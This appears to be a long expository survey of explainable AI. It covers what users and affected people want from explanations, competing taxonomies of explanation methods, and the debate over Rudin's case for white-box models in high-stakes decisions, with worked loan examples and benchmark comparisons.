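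In the survey, participants were curious about nearly everything. When the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, most lost interest, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". Only those who worked with AI or were especially keen on birds stayed interested. But everyone wanted information that would help them use the app. Fourteen of the 20 hoped explanations would teach them to identify birds themselves, and four wanted to learn how to take better photographs or recordings for the app.

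Eight participants asked for the app to show a confidence score, a feature the IBM practitioners had repeatedly dismissed as unhelpful. The practitioners may have misjudged their users, or a score may be more useful to someone who can look at the bird again and decide. Two participants had already run their own "what if" tests, changing a recording or removing the location to see what effect it had. Few people may ask a designer such questions, but some will look for the answers themselves if the software lets them.

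The favourite style of explanation, preferred by 14 participants, matched parts of the user's photograph to parts of birds in the training photographs. Participants disagreed about heat maps like those Grad-CAM produces, which the field relies on heavily to explain image classifiers. Ten found them too coarse or uninformative, and a common complaint was that they simply highlighted the bird. Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model and drew all the explanations themselves, so their result shows what people would like to see, but not whether any method could produce it truthfully for this app. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach users the mistake.

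People who may be subject to a system's decisions have other concerns. In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with little knowledge of AI had to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems. The first, developed for Austria's public employment service but never put into use, predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work. The second was a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly person falls. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each could question a researcher freely for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with a shortened version of the question bank to consult.

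The participants asked 388 questions, of which 158 were about the system's context or use: why anyone wanted it, who was responsible for it, or how it would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers. Schmude and colleagues found none of these forms of question in the original bank. The employment system used logistic regression, a white-box model like the loan formula, but participants could not have learned from its coefficients why the employment service wanted it.

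The study also gives a reason to be cautious about using the question bank to measure what people want to know. Participants asked most of their questions about data, and many about technical details, only after seeing the bank, which seems to have prompted some of them. Questions about which features a system uses, however, mostly came before participants saw it.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 112 questions in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*. The questions cover six parts of a data analysis: the data, the set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and how the results reach the user. The researchers also surveyed current software tools and found critical gaps in coverage. They attribute much of the problem to a narrow focus on the model's output. An engineer may hand over a ranking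 of influential variables and consider the model explained, but the manager who receives it still wants to know whether the data are reliable and what a practical intervention would change.

That complaint fits what the IBM practitioners and the Austrian participants said. But Paterakis and colleagues say their work draws on the literature and their own experience, so a gap in their survey is a question that experts think a tool should answer. They also recognise only data scientists, data analysts, and domain experts who make decisions as users, which excludes the refused applicant.

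### Several roles, or no wish for an explanation

Stakeholders don't always fit into one fixed class. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and all but two had experience of more than one role. A developer might also train users, for example, and an end user might write some software. Interviewees in the same class also wanted different things, because their responsibilities differed. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* also objects to fixed classes, and adds that people take on viewpoints other than their own at different times. It relies on interviews by Hoffman's team, apparently the same ones, so the two papers probably count as one piece of evidence.

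Langer and colleagues had already acknowledged that a person can belong to several classes, which they describe as prototypes. One reply is therefore to classify situations, which people can move between. In an example from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, a doctor stays in the same class but asks different questions. She wants an overview when she first learns to use a risk-assessment system, and the reasons for one patient's score when she treats that patient. The same work describes a proposal by Suresh and colleagues to replace classes with two properties, what a person knows and what they are trying to do.

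The scoresheet records which questions a system can answer, whoever asks them, so a buyer can fill it in without deciding whether a loan officer is a user or a domain expert. It has boxes for "why", "why not" and comparison questions, each for past and future behaviour. It also has boxes for hypothetical questions such as "how to be that".

The five classes of people remain useful as a checklist, since a bank that goes through them will remember to consider the applicant, but they are a poor guide to what the explanation should contain.

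A second difficulty is that only about half of the professionals interviewed said they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to differences in skills, roles and immediate goals. Some interviewees wanted access to an engineer they trusted, and people needed to know how a system fails as much as how it works. The sample limits how far the figure applies, because all 18 interviewees had postgraduate degrees and were well into their careers, and none took part as someone refused a loan by a system.

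Even so, Merlin's users were also unwilling to look for technical details, and one IBM practitioner reported that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted. These findings count against showing everyone an explanation all the time, but not against having one ready, since people tend to ask "why" when something surprises them. Lack of interest can also mean that people have given up. One job-seeker in the Austrian study thought the system represented the agency's interests instead of his or her own, and Schmude and colleagues suggest that people who believe their voice is irrelevant can stop trying to understand. A bank that offered explanations only to those who asked would miss such people.

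### Rewriting one explanation for several readers

Some developers have tried to explain one model to several audiences. Hoffman and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration, AI Explainability 360, with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. The screens range from explanations based on individual cases to large-scale views of the data.

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to adapt the wording to the reader. Their system, XstrAI, uses the same SHAP scores for one medical prediction to produce separate texts for the patient, the clinician and a data scientist. One language-model agent plans what to emphasise, a second writes the text, and a third checks it against the scores and can send it back at most twice.

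In one case, a draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons a model had predicted a stroke, although both had negative scores, meaning they had pushed the prediction away from stroke. The checking agent caught the error, which a patient could not have noticed, and returned the draft to the writer.

Musicco and colleagues compared XstrAI's explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions with those of 11 alternatives. They used language models from three families as judges and also surveyed readers from each audience. XstrAI's texts rated higher than every alternative for patients and clinicians. For data scientists, simpler systems that named the audience in a single prompt did better, perhaps because these readers need less translation.

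All three readers still get an answer to the same question, "why". The checking agent rejects any advice on treatment or lifestyle, which is a sensible precaution because SHAP scores do not predict what would happen if a patient changed one input. A patient who wants to know how to lower her predicted risk is asking "how to be that", which cannot be answered by rewording the scores.

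## Classifying by several independent dimensions

SHAP scores are numbers that explain a single output of a model. They come from a method separate from that model, and a language model can turn them into prose for a patient. A classification that begins with a single division has to put one of these facts first. Some researchers therefore describe each method along several dimensions at once, as a library catalogue records a book's author, subject and date separately.

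### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed taxonomies of explanation methods. The papers shared three distinctions: white-box or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Otherwise they followed four different approaches.

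| Approach | What it sorts by | Typical categories | Readers it suits, according to Speith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How a method gets information from the model | Altering inputs; using the model's structure; combining other explanations | Developers of new methods |
| Result-based | What a method produces | Feature importance; surrogate model; examples | People choosing a method for an application |
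| Conceptual | Several separate dimensions | Stage; model dependence; scope | People who want an overview of the field |
| Mixed | A different principle at each level | White-box or post-hoc, then model-agnostic or model-specific, then kinds of explanation | Newcomers |

Speith uses Samek and Müller's taxonomy as the example of the functioning-based approach. The taxonomy by McDermid and colleagues mostly follows the result-based approach. Five papers are conceptual, and the other four are mixed, including the surveys by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis.

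The lowest level of the mixed taxonomies lists simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation as if each method could belong to only one of them. LIME fits all four, including visual explanation, because it can show its result as highlighted patches of an image. This criticism applies more to the diagram in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey than to the text, which gives LIME two of the labels.

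Two of the mixed taxonomies, one of them by Belle and Papantonis, list visual and local explanation only for model-agnostic methods. Speith calls this unfounded. Grad-CAM is a counterexample, since it draws a heat map for one image and works only on convolutional networks. Speith still recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they cover so many methods. He also warns readers to treat them with caution, though newcomers are the least able to do so.

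### The same method in different places

Speith also compared where the taxonomies put particular methods. Belle and Papantonis class counterfactuals as local explanations, while McDermid and colleagues class them as example-based. TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user influences a model's output, is a "concept model" in one taxonomy and a "meta-explanation" in another. LIME appears under surrogate models, simplification and feature importance, although the first two are different names for the same category.

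Two classifications disagree about integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, both feature relevance methods for neural networks. McDermid and colleagues classify integrated gradients as a method that uses gradients and DeepLIFT as one that alters the input. Samek and Müller classify them the other way round.

Both placements make sense once one looks at the calculation. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, moves towards the actual input in small steps, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each input's average gradient by the total change in that input. Suppose the black-box lender's model follows the formula

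f = 0.60 − 0.20a − 0.10b − 0.10ab

where a stands for late payments and b for income, and both run from 0 (the average applicant) to 1 (the applicant who wants an explanation). This reproduces all four probabilities in the lender's table. The gradient for late payments is −0.20 − 0.10b, which goes from −0.20 to −0.30 along the path. Its average is −0.25, the same as her SHAP score for late payments. The calculation needs gradients, which come from inside the model, but it takes them at altered inputs. DeepLIFT also combines the two, because it compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. The two papers disagree because each method does two things and their categories allow only one.

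### Speith's three remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database and a decision tree. The taxonomy starts from the conceptual approach and adds functioning, result and output format as dimensions, along with details such as the type of input data. A method can have several entries in one dimension. LIME's result, for example, is both a surrogate model and a set of feature scores.

The database would record these entries for as many methods as possible, and users could search and sort it. The decision tree would ask questions to lead a person to a method, perhaps starting with whether the system already exists or the developers can still design it to be understandable. Several questions could lead to the same method, and fields where lives are at stake could have their own trees. Speith drew the combined taxonomy but only outlined the other two.

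Adding dimensions does not settle every dispute about how to classify a method. Speith's new taxonomy puts both counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, although a counterfactual assigns no scores. He suggests subcategories to separate the two.

### Fifty surveys and 36 descriptors

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to merge the existing schemes into one. They collected terms from more than 70 surveys, reviewed more than 50 of them in detail, identified synonyms, and arranged the remaining terms in the order someone would follow to build an explanation system. First comes the problem definition, which covers the task and how understandable the model already is. Next comes the explanator, the part that produces explanations, which is described by properties such as its input, its output and whether users can interact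 with it. Last come metrics for the quality of the result.

Asking about the task first can rule out some methods. Schwalbe and Finzel note that many methods for classifiers need the model's continuous score, not only its final decision. RISE, for example, randomly dims patches of an image and records how the model's confidence in a class changes. If the bank's system returned only "approve" or "refuse", a method like this could not detect changes in confidence too small to reverse the decision.

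They say the taxonomy covers every aspect they found in the literature, in a search that ended in early 2021. They do not analyze who needs an explanation and why, and refer readers to other surveys for that. In *Approaching Principles of XAI*, Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber object that both this taxonomy and Speith's omit the goal and the target group. Their own taxonomy has nine dimensions and begins with those two.

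*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), an earlier scheme, already included goal and target group. It proposes that every explanation method come with a standard document, similar to a data sheet for an electronic component. The document has 36 entries in five groups.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Types of model and data the method works with; computing time |
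| Operational | 10 | Intended audience; purpose; whether the explanation is causal |
| Usability | 11 | Whether it is truthful, brief, and suggests something the person can do |
| Safety | 4 | What it reveals about the model; whether it is stable |
| Validation | 2 | User studies; synthetic experiments |

The safety entries include how many explanations a person would need to copy the model, which most designers would not think to ask if they used only the model-based classification or the six questions. For the loan formula, very few are needed. The refused applicant can gain the 1.1 points she lacks with either 27.5 thousand more income or 11 more years in her job. Anyone who knows both figures can work out that the bank treats a year in a job as worth 2.5 thousand in income. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", to avoid revealing exact thresholds, but the applicant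 would then know less about what she has to do.

The fact sheets should also state whether they describe a method in theory or a particular software implementation, because the software may lack properties that the method has in theory. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021), the same researchers add that post-hoc methods consist of interchangeable parts that someone has to choose and adjust for each use. Two explanations both called LIME may therefore need different entries.

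### Three axes and six cases

Most of these schemes share three dimensions, often drawn as axes: stage (built in or post-hoc), model dependence (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global).

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses these axes to classify methods for AI that analyses scanned tissue slides. It surveys over 100 studies and finds that most methods in this field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The table places six cases on the same axes. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people recognise, such as dead tissue in a slide, then computes its output from those predictions. Attention weights are numbers in a network that set how much each part of the input contributes to a later calculation.

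| Case | Stage | Model dependence | Scope | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-formula coefficients | Built in | Specific to linear and logistic regression | Global | Whether model dependence applies |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Model-agnostic | Local | Little |
| SHAP for trees | Post-hoc | Specific to tree models | Local; global when averaged over many cases | Whether to classify SHAP or each version of it |
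| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | Specific to convolutional networks | Local | Little |
| Concept-bottleneck model | Built in | Specific to this design | Local; global if the final step is simple | How much of the model is readable |
| Attention weights | Built in | Specific to networks with attention | Local | Whether "built in" means understandable |

Innani and colleagues call the axes independent, meaning that a method's position on one does not determine its position on another. The loan formula is a problem for this claim because its coefficients explain only their own model, so they could never be model-agnostic. Speith says that model dependence is a meaningful question only for post-hoc methods, and Ronge and colleagues say the same. If they are right, the three axes give six combinations instead of eight.

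Ronge and colleagues also think "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" are the ends of a spectrum, because the terms combine several questions: whether a method works on every type of model, needs access to the internals, and changes the model. SHAP for trees needs the internals but doesn't change the model. Another method they discuss adds a text generator to an image network and retrains the combination. They call it post-hoc because it starts from an existing network, although the network it explains is no longer the original.

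Sokol and Flach add a middle category to the spectrum for methods that suit a family of models. They also add one to scope, for explanations that cover a group of cases. For example, the bank could tell applicants who have two late payments and have just started a job that they need an income of at least 65 thousand. That statement applies to more than one applicant but does not describe the whole formula.

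The disputes about stage matter more, because people may assume they can understand a model if its explanation is built in. Innani and colleagues define a built-in explanation as part of the model's own computation. Attention weights meet this definition, because the network calculates them while producing its output. But a network with attention can have billions of other parameters, so it remains a black box in the sense used here. Innani and colleagues discuss attention together with gradient-based methods, which are post-hoc, and say they do so for convenience.

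Concept-bottleneck models are harder to classify. If the final step is a short weighted sum of concepts, a pathologist can check it as easily as an applicant can check the loan formula. But the step from image to concepts is usually a large neural network, which nobody can work through by hand. The model is therefore part white-box and part black-box, and a single entry under "stage" doesn't show this. Such cases are to be expected if, as Sokol and Flach's 2021 paper argues, opacity is a continuous scale and a model's place on it depends partly on what the reader already knows.

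### Introspective explanation and post-hoc rationalisation

An alternative to the stage axis classifies explanations by where their information comes from rather than when they are produced. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026), which dates from 2018 but was posted recently, takes this approach. It calls an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision and keeps the meaning of that process. A post-hoc rationalisation comes from a separate system or from observing the model's behaviour from outside. Explanations can lie anywhere on a continuum between these extremes.

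This scale separates methods that the stage axis groups together. LIME and saliency maps are both post-hoc, but LIME only queries the model, while a saliency map uses the network's gradients, so it is partly introspective. Sheh and Monteath caution that such a method may not reflect the exact operation that produced the decision. Much like Gilpin and colleagues, they accept that a printout of a network's weights and activations would qualify in a trivial sense.

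Decision trees usually qualify as introspective, but not always. Suppose a lender wants to approve applicants whose savings exceed their debts, and both amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 100 thousand. Comparing the two amounts would decide every case, but a standard tree can test only one input at a time. It could divide debts into 25 bands and set a savings threshold for each, but this takes 50 leaves and still misclassifies 1% of applicants. Sheh and Monteath say that such a tree gives no introspective explanation, because a person can learn as little from its rules as from a network's weights.

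That conclusion goes too far, because an applicant's path through the tree still shows exactly how the tree produced its output, even though it obscures the simple idea behind the rules. The example does show that a model's form can make it hard to understand even when each path is short. Recording an explanation's source and its usefulness as separate dimensions would be clearer.

Sheh and Monteath's other dimensions are depth and scope. From an explanation with attribute-level depth, the applicant learns that her two late payments lost her 1.6 points. From a model-level explanation, she also learns why the bank deducts 0.8 points for each, which requires knowing how the bank fitted the formula to past loans. Sheh and Monteath find that researchers have largely neglected model-level explanations. Scope distinguishes justifying particular decisions from teaching a person about the model more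 generally, for instance by showing which cases it treats as similar.

Sheh and Monteath then match these dimensions to uses. When a service robot surprises its owner, a plausible rationalisation may be enough, and they even suggest that an explanation people accept may be better than the true one. For investigations and legal compliance, they require an introspective explanation. A loan refusal also needs an introspective explanation, since a plausible but false reason could lead the applicant to spend years correcting the wrong thing.

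### Hybrid methods

Some methods combine several procedures, so a single label, even a correct one, describes only part of them. One method for recommendation systems computes Shapley values to find the most influential inputs, then searches for a counterfactual by changing those inputs first. For the black-box lender's applicant, it would try changing her late payments before her income, because the late payments lowered her result more. Zhong points out that such a method can correctly have several labels, here feature relevance and counterfactual.

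His General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE) therefore labels each step as interpreting the data, reading the model's mechanism, recording the model's outputs, carrying out additional analysis, or selecting and presenting the findings. It also records which steps use the results of which others. In the example, additional analysis occurs twice, first to compute the scores and then to search for a change.

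Whether CBM-zero counts as built-in or post-hoc depends on which model is being explained. It analyzes an existing black-box model post-hoc to build a concept layer for it. The result is a new model whose final step people can inspect directly, so the explanation of that step is built in.

The framework can also reveal a gap that the usual labels miss. If the bank runs LIME on an index blended from forty account statistics, the explanation is correctly labeled "local" and "post-hoc", but it is useless to an applicant who does not know what the index means. A GFGE classification would show that the interpretation of the data is missing.

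Zhong compared GFGE with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and a third framework by applying all three to the same three methods. He chose the methods to illustrate different difficulties and did all the coding alone. The comparison shows what GFGE can record, but not whether two people using it would record the same things.

### Completeness against ease of use

The three axes are easy to remember, but they cannot separate some of the methods a bank would most want to compare. LIME and Kernel SHAP are both post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, and so is a search that finds a counterfactual by querying the bank's 500 trees with altered applications. Only the counterfactual shows the applicant what would get her approved. A fourth dimension, for the kind of result a method produces, would capture this difference.

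Innani and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, because they recommend methods by clinical question rather than by position on the axes. Their five questions include where the model focused and what would flip its prediction. Within the last question, they distinguish three kinds of doubtful case. They recommend a counterfactual for a case close to the decision boundary, examining the most similar training cases when those have conflicting labels, and measuring the distance from known examples when a case is unlike anything in the training data. All three methods would count as local explanations, so a pathologist could not choose between them by scope.

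At the other extreme, Speith says that more than 30 dimensions destroy the overview people expect from a taxonomy, though he grants that Sokol and Flach were listing properties, not making a taxonomy. The length is less of a problem if a method's developer fills in all 36 entries on the sheet once and the bank looks up only the few it cares about, such as computing time and audience. Speith's proposed database would make the lookup even easier.

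Methods can be hard to classify on every dimension. Ronge and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to four well-known methods and had to infer the target group for three of them, because it was unclear in the original papers. Designers can confuse the terms of even a short scheme. In discussing legal compliance, Sheh and Monteath swap the names of two of their three dimensions and refer to a "depth" of justification that they had earlier defined as a kind of scope.

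There is little evidence that any of these schemes helps people choose a method. Schwalbe and Finzel present their classification of more than 50 methods as evidence that their taxonomy is practical, but it shows only that they could use it themselves. Sokol and Flach demonstrate theirs with a completed sheet for LIME. Zhong reports no user study but proposes testing whether at least two independent coders agree on the labels when they apply fixed rules to unfamiliar methods. To find out whether the labels help, researchers would have to give the same task to engineers with and without a taxonomy and compare the explanations they produced. None of these works reports such an experiment.

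A useful scheme would also have to influence people who choose a method for convenience, as many of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents said they did. A database entry that linked to working software might matter more to them than another dimension.

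## The case for using only white-box models when the stakes are high

A taxonomy that separates white-box models from post-hoc explanations treats both as acceptable ways to make a system explainable. Rudin disagrees when a decision can seriously harm someone, as in bail, medical treatment or credit. She argues that developers should then build a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box afterwards. Her argument does not extend to uses where mistakes do little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives handwriting recognition and online advertising as examples, and says that machine learning developed essentially for such uses.

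### Rudin's premises

Rudin's first premise is that a black box is often no more accurate than a white-box model. When the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of late payments, she finds that much simpler models, such as logistic regression, perform about as well as neural networks or tree ensembles. She helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team improved its predictions far more by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data. Rudin concludes that making a model more readable can lead to better predictions rather than reduce their accuracy.

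She also argues that post-hoc explanations can misreport what a black box does, which the next section examines.

Another premise is that people often have to combine a model's score with facts the model lacks. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for that separately, and some may not know they need to. If they could read the model, they could see the omission at once.

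Finally, complicated models make mistakes more likely in everyday use. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, the share for 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model with three inputs, it would be about 3%.

The premise about accuracy matters most. If a white-box model predicts equally well, even a small risk of misleading explanations or typing errors is reason enough to prefer it. If it predicts worse, someone has to weigh those risks against its extra mistakes. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a complete black box, but says she has never come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit.

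### The view that transparency costs accuracy

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart that showed more accurate kinds of model as less explainable. Rudin objects that the chart has no units and was not based on data. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues likewise say that there is a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency, but add that understanding a system can help people correct its deficiencies, such as bias in the training data or a meaningless variable that drives the output. They also accept Rudin's point that a complex model is not necessarily more accurate when the data are well structured and the features are good. They expect a trade-off when the relationship to be learned is complex and there are enough varied data to train a complex model.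 The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often those conditions occur.

Babic and Cohen (2023) share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but not her optimism about accuracy. They argue that an interpretable model can be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to acknowledge this. A person who rejects Rudin's first premise can still want a white-box model, but then has to justify the loss of accuracy.

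### Pneumonia, reoffending and credit

A well-known medical example dates from the 1990s, when researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.) But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The researchers chose logistic regression because they feared that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see.

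In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem with an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. On records of 14,199 patients, it reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but doctors could see this in the model and correct it.

Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the fault. Patients with asthma in the test data had survived for the same reason as those in the training data, so a model that rated them low-risk scored well. This supports Rudin's claim that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses part of a readable model's value.

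Her own main example is a list of rules for predicting reoffending. The complete model predicts an arrest within two years if a person

1. is male and aged 18 to 20,
2. is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
3. has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

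With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included in the list. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses mathematical results to exclude most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error on data from Broward County, Florida. Neither predicts very well. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that, on data from the same county, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and a linear model using only age and previous convictions about 67%.

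These results are a good reason to replace COMPAS, but they are weak evidence about whether complex models predict better than simple ones. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if its owner published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

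Credit scoring allows a fairer comparison between white-box and black-box models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data.

### How large the gap is in later comparisons

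These examples come mostly from researchers who favour white-box models, and Rudin herself warns that machine learning papers tend to report selected datasets. Larger comparisons are a better test. In an early one, Hand found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020).

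*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared three tree ensembles with four white-box models: a decision tree, two linear regressions and a logistic regression. The models predicted who would fail in a dataset of 1,044 Portuguese school students. In a second dataset, of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, they predicted which houses sold for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them.

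Both times, they assumed officials could act on only a quarter of the cases. They therefore measured both overall accuracy and precision at 25%, the share of correct predictions among the quarter of cases with the highest scores.

| Data | Measure | Best black-box model | Best white-box model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students | Precision at 25% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses | Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
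| Houses | Precision at 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Before rounding, the gaps in accuracy were less than 0.01. The seven-point gap in the last row is important, though. A quarter of the houses is about 5,400, so the white-box model would waste about 380 more inspections. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the choice of model made no difference. However, Bell and colleagues did not try an additive model, which might have narrowed the gap.

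In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Five of the alternatives were black boxes: random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. After 68,500 runs to find good settings for every model, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" for tables of data. This means that white-box models don't always perform worse, but they could still perform worse on average.

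The public benchmark *TabArena* (2025) indicates the average gap. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces TabArena's October 2026 leaderboard, which ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets. The best white-box method is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model related to Caruana and colleagues' and available in the free package *InterpretML* (2019). The top-ranked method, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network already trained on many other tables that can make predictions for a new one without further training.

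The benchmark uses a chess-style rating, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). "Improvability" is how much lower the best method's error is than a given method's, averaged over the datasets. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes every model has its average improvability on the same dataset.

| Model | Type | Rating | Improvability | Error if EBM's is 100 |
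|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 82 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,368 | 17.7% | 96 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 18.1% | 96 |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% | 100 |
| Random forest | Tree ensemble | 1,138 | 23.4% | 103 |
| Linear model | Linear or logistic regression | 949 | 34.6% | 120 |

All the figures are for single models with tuned settings, except Kumo-Tabular's, which are for its default settings.

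EBM beats the random forest and comes close to boosted trees. LightGBM should beat EBM on about 70% of datasets, but by a small margin. If EBM's error were 0.100, LightGBM's would be around 0.096. A linear model such as the loan formula does much worse. So Rudin's first premise holds fairly well when a good additive white-box model is compared with a tree ensemble, the usual choice when she wrote.

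Foundation models have weakened the premise. When TabArena began in 2025, an ensemble of tuned LightGBM models ranked third. By October 2026 it ranked 25th, and most of the entries above it were foundation models. Kumo-Tabular's error is nearly a fifth lower than EBM's, and its rating implies that it would beat EBM on more than 98% of datasets. Foundation models are also very hard to interpret, since even a small one, TabAbax, has nearly 29 million parameters.

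Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, report a better result for additive models on another collection of 300 datasets. Their model came 11th of 29 methods at predicting numbers and seventh of 32 at classification. But it includes a term for every pair of inputs, so for a table with 20 inputs, a reader would have to study 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. A version without the pairs did worse, so the terms that make the model more accurate also make it harder to read.

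Their more interesting experiment tested models on cases unlike those in the training data. They removed a connected region of cases from each dataset, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the removed region. Both models usually got worse, but LightGBM lost more accuracy than the additive model on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.25 in R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. Two datasets with very large differences raised that average, but the median was still substantial, at about 0.12. A lender that starts to serve a new kind of customer faces this problem, and an ordinary benchmark would not reveal it. The experiment included no foundation models, so it is unclear whether they share LightGBM's weakness.

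The average gap is a poor guide to any particular problem. Obster, for instance, found that the more interpretable algorithms tended to predict less accurately on bicycle traffic data from four cities. A bank or hospital has to compare models on its own data, using the measure that matters for its decisions.

### Why many good models make a simple one likelier

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate white-box models often exist. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. For a family of models F, an error measure L and a tolerance ε, it is

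R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model) + ε }

The Rashomon effect is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The statistician Leo Breiman used the term to describe how very different models can fit the same data about equally well.

Rudin argues that a large set of good models probably includes one that people can read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee this. Models can be pictured as points, with similar models close together. Roughly, if every point has a simple model nearby, any large enough region of good models must contain a simple one. The argument fails if simple models cannot come close to the complex ones.

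An example with invented figures shows the effect. Two lenders each have 1,000 past borrowers, 250 in each of four groups. The table gives the number who repaid.

| Group | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments, high income | 200 | 240 |
| No late payments, low income | 130 | 230 |
| Late payments, high income | 130 | 230 |
| Late payments, low income | 60 | 10 |

A rule must approve or refuse each group, so there are 16 possible rules. For both lenders, the best rule approves everyone except people with both late payments and a low income. It is correct for 65% of A's borrowers and 94% of B's.

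A simpler rule ignores income and approves anyone without late payments. It differs from the best rule only for the third group. For lender A, it is wrong about 130 people in that group instead of 120, so accuracy falls by one point to 64%. For lender B, it is wrong about 230 instead of 20, and accuracy falls to 73%. With a tolerance of two points, A's Rashomon set has four of the 16 rules, including both sensible rules that use a single input, while B's has only the best rule.

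The lenders differ in how predictable their borrowers are. In lender A's middle groups, the outcome is almost 50/50, so it hardly matters what a rule predicts for them. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) generalises this point. When outcomes are unpredictable, a complex model may learn accidents of the training data. Analysts therefore choose from a simpler family of models, and a larger share of that family then performs almost as well as its best member. By this theory, a short rule list should do well at predicting reoffending, where accuracy remains around 65%.

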